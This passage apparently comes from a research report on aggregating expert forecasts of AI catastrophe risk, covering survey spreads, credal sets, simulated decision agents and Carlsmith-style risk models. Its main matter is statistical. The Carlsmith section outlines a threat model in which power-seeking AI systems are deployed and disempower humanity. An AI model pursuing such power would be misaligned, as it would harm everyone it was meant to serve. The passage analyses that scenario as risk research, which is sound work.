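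The institute's summary gives only medians for catastrophe, but its results on another question show how widely experts can disagree around a median. In 2025, LEAP's 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median for 2040 was 60 per cent. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less and a quarter gave 81 per cent or more. A tenth gave 10 per cent or less, and a tenth gave 95 per cent or more.

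If the experts' odds of catastrophe differed by the same factors, the middle 80 per cent of their answers for 2100 would run from about 0.4 to 40 per cent, around the median of 5 per cent. This is only an illustration, but older surveys on human extinction from AI found even wider spreads.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A wide spread of forecasts can arise because each expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts to each. The calculation needs a whole distribution from every expert. For an uncertain quantity, the institute asks for three percentiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th), fits a distribution to each expert's answers and then pools the distributions. The variance of the pool splits exactly into two parts:

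total variance = average variance within experts + variance of the experts' means

The median of the experts' central estimates shows neither how unsure each expert is nor how much the experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes also reports the medians of the experts' quartiles, which show only the first. For example, in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives this century. The 26 years between those quartiles show how unsure a typical expert is, and would be the same if the experts' central estimates were much further apart. If disagreement between experts were as large as a typical expert's uncertainty on this question, and the distributions were roughly bell-shaped, the middle half of the pooled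 distribution would be √2 times as wide, spanning about 37 years.

Neither half of the variation is imprecision in the sense of a credal set, since each expert's percentiles can come from one precise distribution.

The equal split also shouldn't be applied to the catastrophe question. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, an expert's own variance is p(1 − p), which measures chance, not how firmly she holds p. If one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.25, their disagreement accounts for only 14 per cent of the total variance under the formula, although their estimates differ by a factor of 250. When each expert gives a single probability, the answers leave out any doubt she has about her own number, and taking the median then removes all the visible disagreement between experts.

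### Safety leaders and AI researchers in 2026

People who work on existential risk gave much higher figures than LEAP's experts. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in that field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the mean was 34.1 per cent and the median 25 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent.

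The organisers invited people who already worked on such risks. These respondents don't represent experts in general, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to work on it. The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with today's humans gone.

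The published figures are detailed enough to compare the point summaries from the first section on real answers:

| Point summary | Value for the 59 safety leaders |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.31 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.341 |
| Midpoint of the full range | 0.50 |
| Maximum-entropy representative | 0.50 |

The geometric figure is an approximation that spreads each quarter of the respondents evenly between the published quartiles and extremes. (The same method gives an arithmetic mean of about 0.35, close to the true one.)

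The highest summary is twice the lowest. A precaution that costs 0.3 times the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that loss is any figure in the table except the median. If it costs 0.1 times the loss, it is worth taking on all five summaries and on the estimates of at least three quarters of the respondents.

A few people account for much of the difference. Nine respondents answered 70 per cent or more, and their answers make up nearly a third of the arithmetic mean. If all nine had said 30 per cent instead, the mean would have been 0.28 or lower and the median would still have been 0.25. The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest answers. The maximum-entropy value is 0.50 for any range that contains 0.50, so individual answers hardly affect it.

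The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The researchers gave a mean chance of 18.3 per cent, and a median of 10 per cent, that AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of them answered at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent answered at least 25 per cent. Only a tenth of those invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

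*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which had 2,778 participants in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who saw the same wording gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. Between the rounds, the median doubled to 10 per cent while the mean rose by an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to another when few answers change. In the later round, 51 per cent of the researchers answered 10 per cent or more, so a small shift would have put the median below 10, perhaps back at 5. An analyst who used the median would report that the risk had doubled, although opinion as a whole may have moved only a little.

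### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had found wide disagreement in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The gap was proportionally larger over shorter periods. The medians were 0.03 and 1.1 per cent for 2050, and 0.0001 and 0.02 per cent for 2030, a factor of 200.

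The spread within each group was far wider than the gap between the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The estimates of all but two of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

A geometric mean works badly for answers like these. A single zero makes it zero. Replacing a zero with one in a quadrillion avoids that, but if just one respondent's answer changes from the median to one in a quadrillion, the pooled odds of all 88 fall by about 28 per cent. The same change has little effect on the median or the arithmetic mean.

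Most of that 100-billion-fold range doesn't affect decisions either. People who put the risk at one in a million or one in a trillion would all refuse a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it prevents. Disagreement matters when some people put the risk above the precaution's cost, measured as a fraction of that loss, and others put it below. The AI experts' answers fall on both sides of almost any cost that a government would consider.

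### Where 0.001 and 0.25 come from

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and were all domain experts referred by staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world's population stays below a million or its annual output stays below a trillion dollars.

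At the start, the median estimate was 0.1 per cent among sceptics and 25 per cent among concerned participants. The running example uses these figures, written as 0.001 and 0.25. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Some accounts of the study quote the first pair and others the second.

The range from 0.001 to 0.25 is narrower than the range of these 22 people's estimates. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so five other sceptics were at or below 0.001 and five other concerned participants were at or above 0.25. A credal set built from group medians can leave out the estimates of almost half the people it is meant to represent.

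After the discussion, the maximum-entropy value of the range between the medians fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and the midpoint fell from 0.1255 to 0.1006, which is still just enough to justify the earlier precaution that costs 0.1. The geometric mean of odds fell only from 0.018 to 0.017. The debate didn't cause all of these changes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

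Few participants changed their minds, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether an evaluation organisation would find certain autonomous abilities in AI systems, but on average they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

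The institute illustrated a fairly informative question of this kind with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. She sees a 20 per cent chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event didn't happen, her estimate would rise to 29.7 per cent. If the precaution costs 0.1, knowing the answer in advance is worth about 0.008 to her, because she could skip the precaution if the event were going to happen. The matching sceptic starts at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 or 0.41 per cent. He would refuse the precaution in either case, so the answer is worth nothing to him. By comparison, a study that settled the dispute completely was worth 0.0495 in the earlier example.

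The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Their disagreement looks more like a choice between two rival models than two readings of independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues found that the arithmetic mean is the right summary of rival models if each is equally likely to be correct. That favours 0.10 over 0.017 as a single figure for this panel, but nothing in the study supports giving the two models equal weight.

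The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30 per cent and the median concerned participant at 40 per cent. Much of the 250-fold disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be. Some sceptics also considered their own low figures alarming. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. If a policy is justified at both figures, the decision to adopt it doesn't depend on which is right.

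### Shared sources and selection

Agreement in a survey is weaker evidence when the respondents have all read the same things. Language models are the clearest example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. The models probably repeat published polls from their training data, so their answers may add almost nothing to those polls. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on a question close to LEAP's, four leading models gave between 1.5 and 7.5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2050.

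Forecasters can also copy one another. The background material for the XPT listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, and four were exactly 5 per cent. Some participants may have treated that as the respectable answer. If so, the experts' median of 3 per cent reflects fewer independent judgements than there were experts.

Who answers the question can affect the estimates even more. At a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the question and to more than two years of AI progress. In the XPT, 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters,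 so part of the difference between the two groups' estimates may come from their social circles rather than their expertise.

A credal set is especially sensitive to which experts are included because it depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. If a panel's highest estimate is 10 per cent, adding one safety leader who answers 95 per cent raises the upper probability to 95 per cent, but the same addition would barely change the median of a panel of 277.

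### Definitions

Surveys of AI catastrophe risk often use very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave a median of 0.3 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That study defined "catastrophic" as over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Estimates also vary with the threshold within LEAP's own panel, whose median expert gave 62 per cent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, compared with 2 per cent for the death of a tenth of humanity.

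An analyst who put all these figures into one credal set would get a very wide range even if no two experts disagreed, because the figures are for different outcomes. Each outcome should have its own range and its own loss.

Published reports can also misstate what a survey question measures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a LEAP result that the institute presented as the probability of rapid AI progress. The panel had actually estimated what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25 per cent even if she saw no chance of rapid progress. The institute later corrected the wording.

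### Accuracy and hidden ranges

Track records don't yet show which end of the range to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Accuracy on these questions is therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent, or the reverse.

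Some critics would use none of these figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of a 2024 essay, argues that the numbers come from no validated model or method and make vague fears look precise. It also argues that a government must give reasons for restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's number alone is not a reason. The essay objects only to estimates of existential risk. One of its writers advises LEAP and considers LEAP's work extremely valuable.

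The objection is strong against a government that quotes 10 per cent as if it were a measurement. It also applies to ranges, because the ends of a panel's range are guesses just as its middle is. But a government that ignores the figures still has to decide whether to take the precaution, and refusing makes sense only if the risk is below some level. The surveys can at least show that many informed people think the risk is above that level, and the government can examine their reasons.

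The surveys also can't show whether a single answer reflects a settled opinion. Suppose every member of a panel thinks the probability of catastrophe is anywhere between 0.001 and 0.25 but writes 0.02 when pressed for one figure. The results would show perfect agreement, and a credal set built from them would have no imprecision. A panel whose members had each studied the matter and firmly believed 0.02 would produce the same data.

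Some participants in the XPT evidently had not settled on their answers. One recalled teammates who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. To measure the imprecision behind LEAP's 5 per cent, the institute would have to ask each expert for a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess, and publish all three.

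## Computer experiments: agents that act on a point and agents that act on a set

Nobody can yet say whether a government would do better by acting on the median expert's estimate of 5 per cent or on the whole spread of answers. In a simulation, researchers choose the true probabilities. They can give one agent a single estimate and another a credal set, have both do the same task, and count each agent's losses.

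### Learning a range and acting on it

Löhr and colleagues build their credal sets from *relative likelihood*. They take the probability that a candidate distribution gives to the observed data and divide it by the probability that the best-fitting candidate gives. They then keep every candidate whose ratio is at least some chosen level α. Suppose a car has crossed a patch of road k times without crashing. The best-fitting crash probability is zero, which makes that record certain. A crash probability of p gives the record a probability of (1 − p)ᵏ, so the set runs from zero to

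1 − α^(1/k)

With α = 0.15, the upper end of the range is 0.85 after one crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the value that best fits the data, is zero in all three cases.

No two medical images are identical, so for images the method counts similar training examples, giving more weight to closer matches. The set is narrower for images that resemble more training examples.

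Löhr and colleagues reduce the set to one distribution with a worst-case rule meant to lower the *tail loss*, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth. They pick a threshold and count only the excess, the part of each loss above it. For each possible prediction, they find the highest expected excess under any distribution in the set, then choose the prediction for which this is lowest. They try different thresholds on data held out from training and use the one that gives the lowest tail loss. The maximum-entropy theorem covers the special case in which the tail includes every loss.

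Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can change a decision even when the probability is known exactly. In the precaution problem, the average loss in the worst tenth of cases without the precaution is 10p, capped at 1. A precaution with a fixed loss of 0.1 is therefore worth taking by this measure whenever p is above 0.01, compared with 0.1 if only expected loss matters.

### The driving task

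In the main test of this method on a sequence of decisions, a simulated car can reach its goal in 8 steps through three hazardous cells or in 26 steps by a safe detour. Each hazardous cell has a 0.1 chance of causing a crash, so the car crashes on about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³) of drives along the short route. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, while the detour's reward is always 14. The agents plan from records with 1,000 observations of every safe cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazardous one.

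Löhr and colleagues compare three agents:

- The first maximizes expected reward using maximum-likelihood estimates. It keeps driving through the hazard and crashes in 27 per cent of drives.
- The second uses the same estimates but minimizes the tail loss over the worst tenth of drives. While the records contain no crashes, it estimates the danger as zero and takes the short route. It switches to the detour once the data show the danger.
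- The third minimizes the same tail loss using the credal set. It takes the detour from the first observation onwards and never crashes.

On a larger map, where the short route crashes in about 13.5 per cent of drives, the second agent still took that route with 67 observations of each hazardous cell. It crossed the hazard in 73 per cent of trials with 90 observations and was safe only with 167 or more. The agent that acted on the set was again safe throughout.

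The third agent gives up 6.4 of the 20.4 points available in expectation on the small map, or 31 per cent, and 5.4 of 169.4 on the large one, or 3 per cent. Most of this loss comes from weighting the tail, which also lowers the second agent's expected reward once it has enough data. The experiment did not include an agent that combined the set with ordinary expected reward, which would have shown the loss due to the set alone. On the small map, the short route has the higher expected reward as long as each hazardous cell's crash probability is below about 0.17. An agent that combined the set with expected reward would therefore start with the detour and could switch after about eleven crossings of each cell without a crash.

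The second agent's failure is also weaker evidence against point summaries than it seems, because its maximum-likelihood estimate of zero is the lowest number in the range. The maximum-entropy value would be 0.5 after one crossing without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. Even at 0.09, a route with three hazardous cells would end in a crash in about 25 per cent of drives, so the worst tenth of drives would all be crashes and a risk-averse agent would take the detour. A Bayesian who began with a uniform distribution over crash probabilities would estimate 1/(k + 2) after k crossings without a crash, or about 0.045 after twenty. That implies crashes in about 13 per cent of drives, so the agent would again take the detour.

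### Medical decisions

A set can also reduce unnecessary caution if its width varies from case to case. Löhr and colleagues simulated a hospital that must send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 8 for admitting a healthy person to intensive care. One group of septic patients has unusual symptoms, and the training data contain only about six of them.

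An agent that minimized expected cost using maximum-likelihood estimates had an average cost of 1.63 and a tail cost of 10.2. An agent that used the set and the risk-averse rule had an average cost of 1.97, which is 21 per cent higher, and a tail cost of 6.7, which is 34 per cent lower. Admitting everybody to intensive care would have had a tail cost of 8.

Applying the same rule to the point estimates, or to a set made from the disagreement among ten neural networks, sent nearly everyone to intensive care at roughly three times the average cost. The new set was wide for unfamiliar patients and narrow for ordinary ones, so the agent could limit its caution to the cases that needed it. With 30 of the unusual patients in the training data instead of six, the advantage largely disappeared, and the tail cost was 7.4 for the point estimates, 6.49 for the new set and 6.36 for the set from ten networks.

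The results on real medical images were similar. Löhr and colleagues trained a network to classify microscope images of tissue and tested it on increasingly distorted ones. They measured the loss over the worst 1, 5 and 20 per cent of cases. Their method matched or beat networks trained specifically to avoid large losses. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean or mildly distorted images but lower on badly distorted ones.

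Varying only α gave a direct comparison between a point and a set. At α = 1, the set shrinks to the maximum-likelihood estimate. This estimate had the lowest mean loss on clean images, but its losses grew fastest as the distortion increased. As α approached zero, the set grew to include every distribution, and the predictions approached equal probabilities for all classes. Those predictions had a low tail loss but a poor mean loss, because they barely depended on the image. A low tail loss alone therefore doesn't show that a set is useful.

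### Which member should represent a learned set?

In *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025), Huang, Park and colleagues first ran the comparison of representatives that Huang repeats in the 2026 thesis. They wanted a classifier small enough to run on a phone to be as well calibrated as a large one. For each input in a sample, they measured the distance between the two models' predicted distributions, then sorted the distances. With 99 inputs and a target of 90 per cent, they would take the 90th smallest distance. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution within that distance of the small model's prediction. If new inputs resemble the sample, the set contains the large model's prediction at least 90 per cent of the time.

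They scored each representative by its *expected calibration error*. They calculated this by grouping predictions by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with more weight for larger groups. As in the image test, the intersection probability had the lowest error on sentence pairs with three possible relations. Compared with the small model alone, it reduced the error by about 4 per cent on the images and about 5 per cent on the sentences. Compared with the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian correction that takes little compute, it reduced the error by about 3 and 2 per cent respectively.

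This test puts maximum entropy at a disadvantage. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, and the set gives its preferred answer a probability between 0.70 and 0.95. The maximum-entropy value is 0.70 and the intersection probability is 0.825. If such answers are right 83 per cent of the time, the first is much too low and the second is almost exactly right. Calibration error penalizes too little confidence as much as too much, whereas the argument for maximum entropy is that it limits the worst expected loss. The experiment is good evidence that the middle of a learned set is a better estimate of a frequency, but it doesn't show which member to use when one kind of error does far more harm than the other.

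The choice of representative also couldn't make up for a set that was too wide. Calibration improved with targets between 85 and 92 per cent, but at higher targets both calibration and accuracy eventually got worse.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory for agents that cannot include a correct model of the world among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent puts weights on some of its uncertainty and leaves the rest as an unweighted set. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records what its policy would have earned in them. This is designed to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, which the ordinary worst-case rule can fail to do.

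Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested such an agent on simulated slot machines. When its set contained only one distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, so the differences between the two agents in the other tests come from the set.

In one test, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, so past results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, and some of them chose the first machine. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an even prior would also have favoured the second.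 The maximum-entropy value does worse than an even prior because it is 0.5 for both machines, which gives no reason to prefer the second, even though both ends of the second machine's range are higher.

A second test measures how much reward agents lose by being cautious. One machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the player can also lose 1,000 on the better machine. The published losses imply a 1 per cent chance of this on each play, and 100 plays per run. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to this. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world.

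| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a safe world, the better machine earns about 70 over 100 plays. The infra-Bayesian agent typically earned about 30, so it lost more than half the available reward by being cautious. The Bayesian agent loses around 600 in a risky world, but only one world in a hundred is risky, so this adds only about 6 to its average regret, less than the infra-Bayesian agent loses through caution.

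The Bayesian agent that failed had a badly wrong starting probability. One play of the better-paying machine gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it is worth avoiding if the chance of a risky world is above 0.04. The agent started at 0.01. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the maximum-entropy value is 0.5, and a Bayesian agent that started there would also have begun by avoiding the trap. As in the driving task, the agent that used a set outperformed one that used an overoptimistic number, and a more pessimistic number would probably have worked too.

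### Betting on a coin

Agents that act on a set of probabilities tend to do worse than agents that act on a point when no outcome is catastrophic. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) simulated agents in a classic decision problem and found that those with sets performed worse in the short run than standard Bayesians. In a follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2025) found that Dempster–Shafer theory has the same problem.

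One known danger is *inertia*, in which a set of opinions fails to narrow as evidence arrives. Suppose the set includes an opinion as firm as if the person had already seen 10,000 tails. After 70 heads in 100 real tosses, that opinion still gives heads a probability below 1 per cent. If the set includes opinions of unlimited firmness in both directions, its range stays at 0 to 1 forever. Löhr and colleagues avoid this by discarding opinions that explain the data badly. But *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a British Society for the Philosophy of Science summary of the 2024 study, reports that the conflict between representing ambiguity and deciding well goes far beyond inertia.

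In an earlier simulation by Peden and Radzvilas, players bet on a coin of unknown bias, and one of them followed Williamson's least-extreme rule. That player did well when it used a low confidence level to turn observed frequencies into a range, and poorly when it used a high one, probably because a high level produces wide ranges, which often contain one half. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a rough 95 per cent interval is 0.42 to 0.98, so the player treats the coin as fair. A 50 per cent interval is about 0.60 to 0.80, so the player uses 0.60 as the probability of heads and can profit from the bias. A Bayesian player with an even prior did about as well as the best versions of the other players.

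### What carries over to expert opinion

Researchers can check a learned set against a reference. Löhr and colleagues used photographs that many people had labelled and counted how often the distribution of human labels fell inside their set. Huang and colleagues could compare theirs with the large model. There is no such reference for a panel's range of 0.001 to 0.25, and no held-out data on catastrophes for tuning a threshold.

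Data on AI catastrophes can't replace the panel either. If we treat the four years since the release of ChatGPT as four crossings without a crash, then with α = 0.15 the annual risk could be anything from 0 to 0.38. Even that range depends on each year's systems being equally dangerous, which few people on either side of the debate believe.

The experiments on sets made from several models are more relevant to expert panels. *probly* (2026) describes a software library with a method that takes the lowest and highest probability that any of several networks gives to each class, just as an analyst does with a panel's estimates. Löhr and colleagues trained ten networks on images of blood cells, built sets in this way, and scored the sets' uncertainty by the entropy difference. When a retinal image was compared with a blood-cell image, the unfamiliar retinal image got the higher score only about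 7 per cent of the time. The networks had learned from the same data and gave similar probabilities even when they had no basis for an answer. Experts who share their sources, as many survey respondents do, could also agree without a basis for their estimates.

The car also had a detour known to be safe, and Löhr and colleagues point out that the agent prefers it only if the cells along it have been observed often enough. A pause in AI development or a ban is less like that detour, because its consequences are also disputed. An honest credal set might be wide both for continuing development and for a pause or ban, so the worst-case rule would not necessarily favour the pause or ban.

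## Case reports: how AI risk models and policy briefs handle expert ranges

The headline figure in an AI risk report often comes from a long calculation based on several experts' ranges. A reader who sees only that figure may not know how far the experts disagreed, or how much the figure depends on the method of averaging. In one well-known case, the same simulation gives a risk of 1.6 or 9.6 per cent, depending on which average the reader quotes.

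### Carlsmith's argument and "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six steps:

- People can build AI systems that plan ahead and understand their own strategic position.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Systems that don't seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do.
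- People deploy some of the harmful systems, which do great damage.
- Those systems go on to disempower nearly all of humanity.
- This is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He multiplied these probabilities to get a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to about 10 per cent.

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist writing as Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar list. The estimates were conditional on someone building advanced AI, and they excluded its deliberate use to cause a catastrophe. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and their product was 18.7 per cent. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

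Froolow then ran a simulation to include the spread of answers. It picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The results had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6 per cent and an arithmetic mean of about 9.6 per cent. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher.

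A smaller example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half the experts give a probability of 0.1 and half give 0.9. The mean for each step is 0.5, and the product of the means is 0.25. Pairing the answers at random gives products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which also have a mean of 0.25 but a median of 0.09. A single low answer makes the product small, so adding steps or widening the disagreement lowers the typical result relative to the mean.

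As the section on decision analysis showed, the mean is the figure that matters for a single choice whose expected loss rises in proportion to the risk. A precaution that costs 5 per cent of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the risk is 9.6 per cent but not if it is 1.6 per cent. The simulations with a risk of at least 50 per cent contribute about 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is already more than 1.6. Anyone who treats the 5,000 results as equally likely to be true therefore can't also put the overall risk at 1.6 per cent.

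Froolow cares more about the distribution than about any average, and argues that society needs different strategies for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. Finding out which one we live in could save enormous sums on unnecessary protection. This is a good argument for research, but it does not make 1.6 per cent the right figure to act on in the meantime.

The fall from 18.7 to 9.6 per cent, about half of the total reduction, reflects a change in the method of averaging, so it does not come from the spread either. Froolow obtained 18.7 per cent by averaging the answers for each step with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers close to certainty. When a simulation picks the answer to each question independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, apart from sampling error.

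The simulation also combines answers from different people, although someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. If each expert in the two-step example gives the same answer for both steps, multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Mixing answers from different experts lowers the mean to 0.25. In reply to critics, Froolow reported that multiplying each respondent's own six answers gave a mean of about 17 per cent and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3 per cent. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the simulation's geometric mean of odds from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. The headline result therefore depended heavily on a few extreme answers, which readers could not see from that number alone.

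### A model that lets users weigh the experts

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model that the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built from the steps in Carlsmith's argument. It contains the estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each step, which imply a median risk of 9.15 per cent. Users can add their own estimates and choose how much weight to give each reviewer. They also weigh Carlsmith's whole argument against more general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster. The model then calculates one overall probability.

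The researchers reproduced Froolow's effect by starting from Carlsmith's 5 per cent and widening the spread around his estimate for every step. The median risk fell to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean hardly changed. They call the apparent reduction in risk an illusion, and point out that disagreement makes the risk look higher if the argument is reversed, so that survival is what requires several steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and experts are evenly split between 0.1 and 0.9 on the chance of solving each. The median chance of survival is then 0.09, so the median risk is 0.91, while the mean risk is 0.75.

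Froolow had borrowed the simulation method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. They wanted to know the chance that there are none to detect. That chance depends on how often the product of the steps is very small, so the spread of the estimates does affect the answer. The probability of catastrophe is instead an average over all the possibilities.

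Two users of the interactive model who reach different answers can trace the difference to particular estimates or weights, which they couldn't do from the final probabilities alone. Suppose Carlsmith's argument gives a risk of 0.10 and the general considerations give 0.02. The weighted average is 0.08 if the argument counts three times as much, and 0.06 if both count equally. A precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 0.07 would therefore be justified only with the first weighting. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the general considerations more influence than the model's default settings do.

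### Models of cyber and biological risk

Estimates of more limited harms can draw on better evidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the damage from nine types of cyberattack. The work comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. For each type, the expected annual damage depends on four factors:

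attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used incident data and case studies to estimate the damage without AI. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other types, the researchers used language models to simulate experts.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains the form of the questions. An expert assumes that an AI system can do every task in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty, then estimates a factor in the risk model for attackers who use that system. The expert gives a most likely value and an interval. Analysts fit a probability distribution to these figures, and a computer draws random values from it.

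The choice of distribution can affect the result. Suppose an expert expects between 5 and 50 attempts a year, with a 5 per cent chance of fewer and a 5 per cent chance of more. A uniform distribution that fits these bounds has a mean of 27.5. A log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, has a mean of about 20. If the expert's most likely value is 10, the log-normal distribution fits much better, but these three figures don't determine how quickly the probabilities fall beyond 50. That rate matters most for estimates of damage, because a few extreme values can account for much of the mean.

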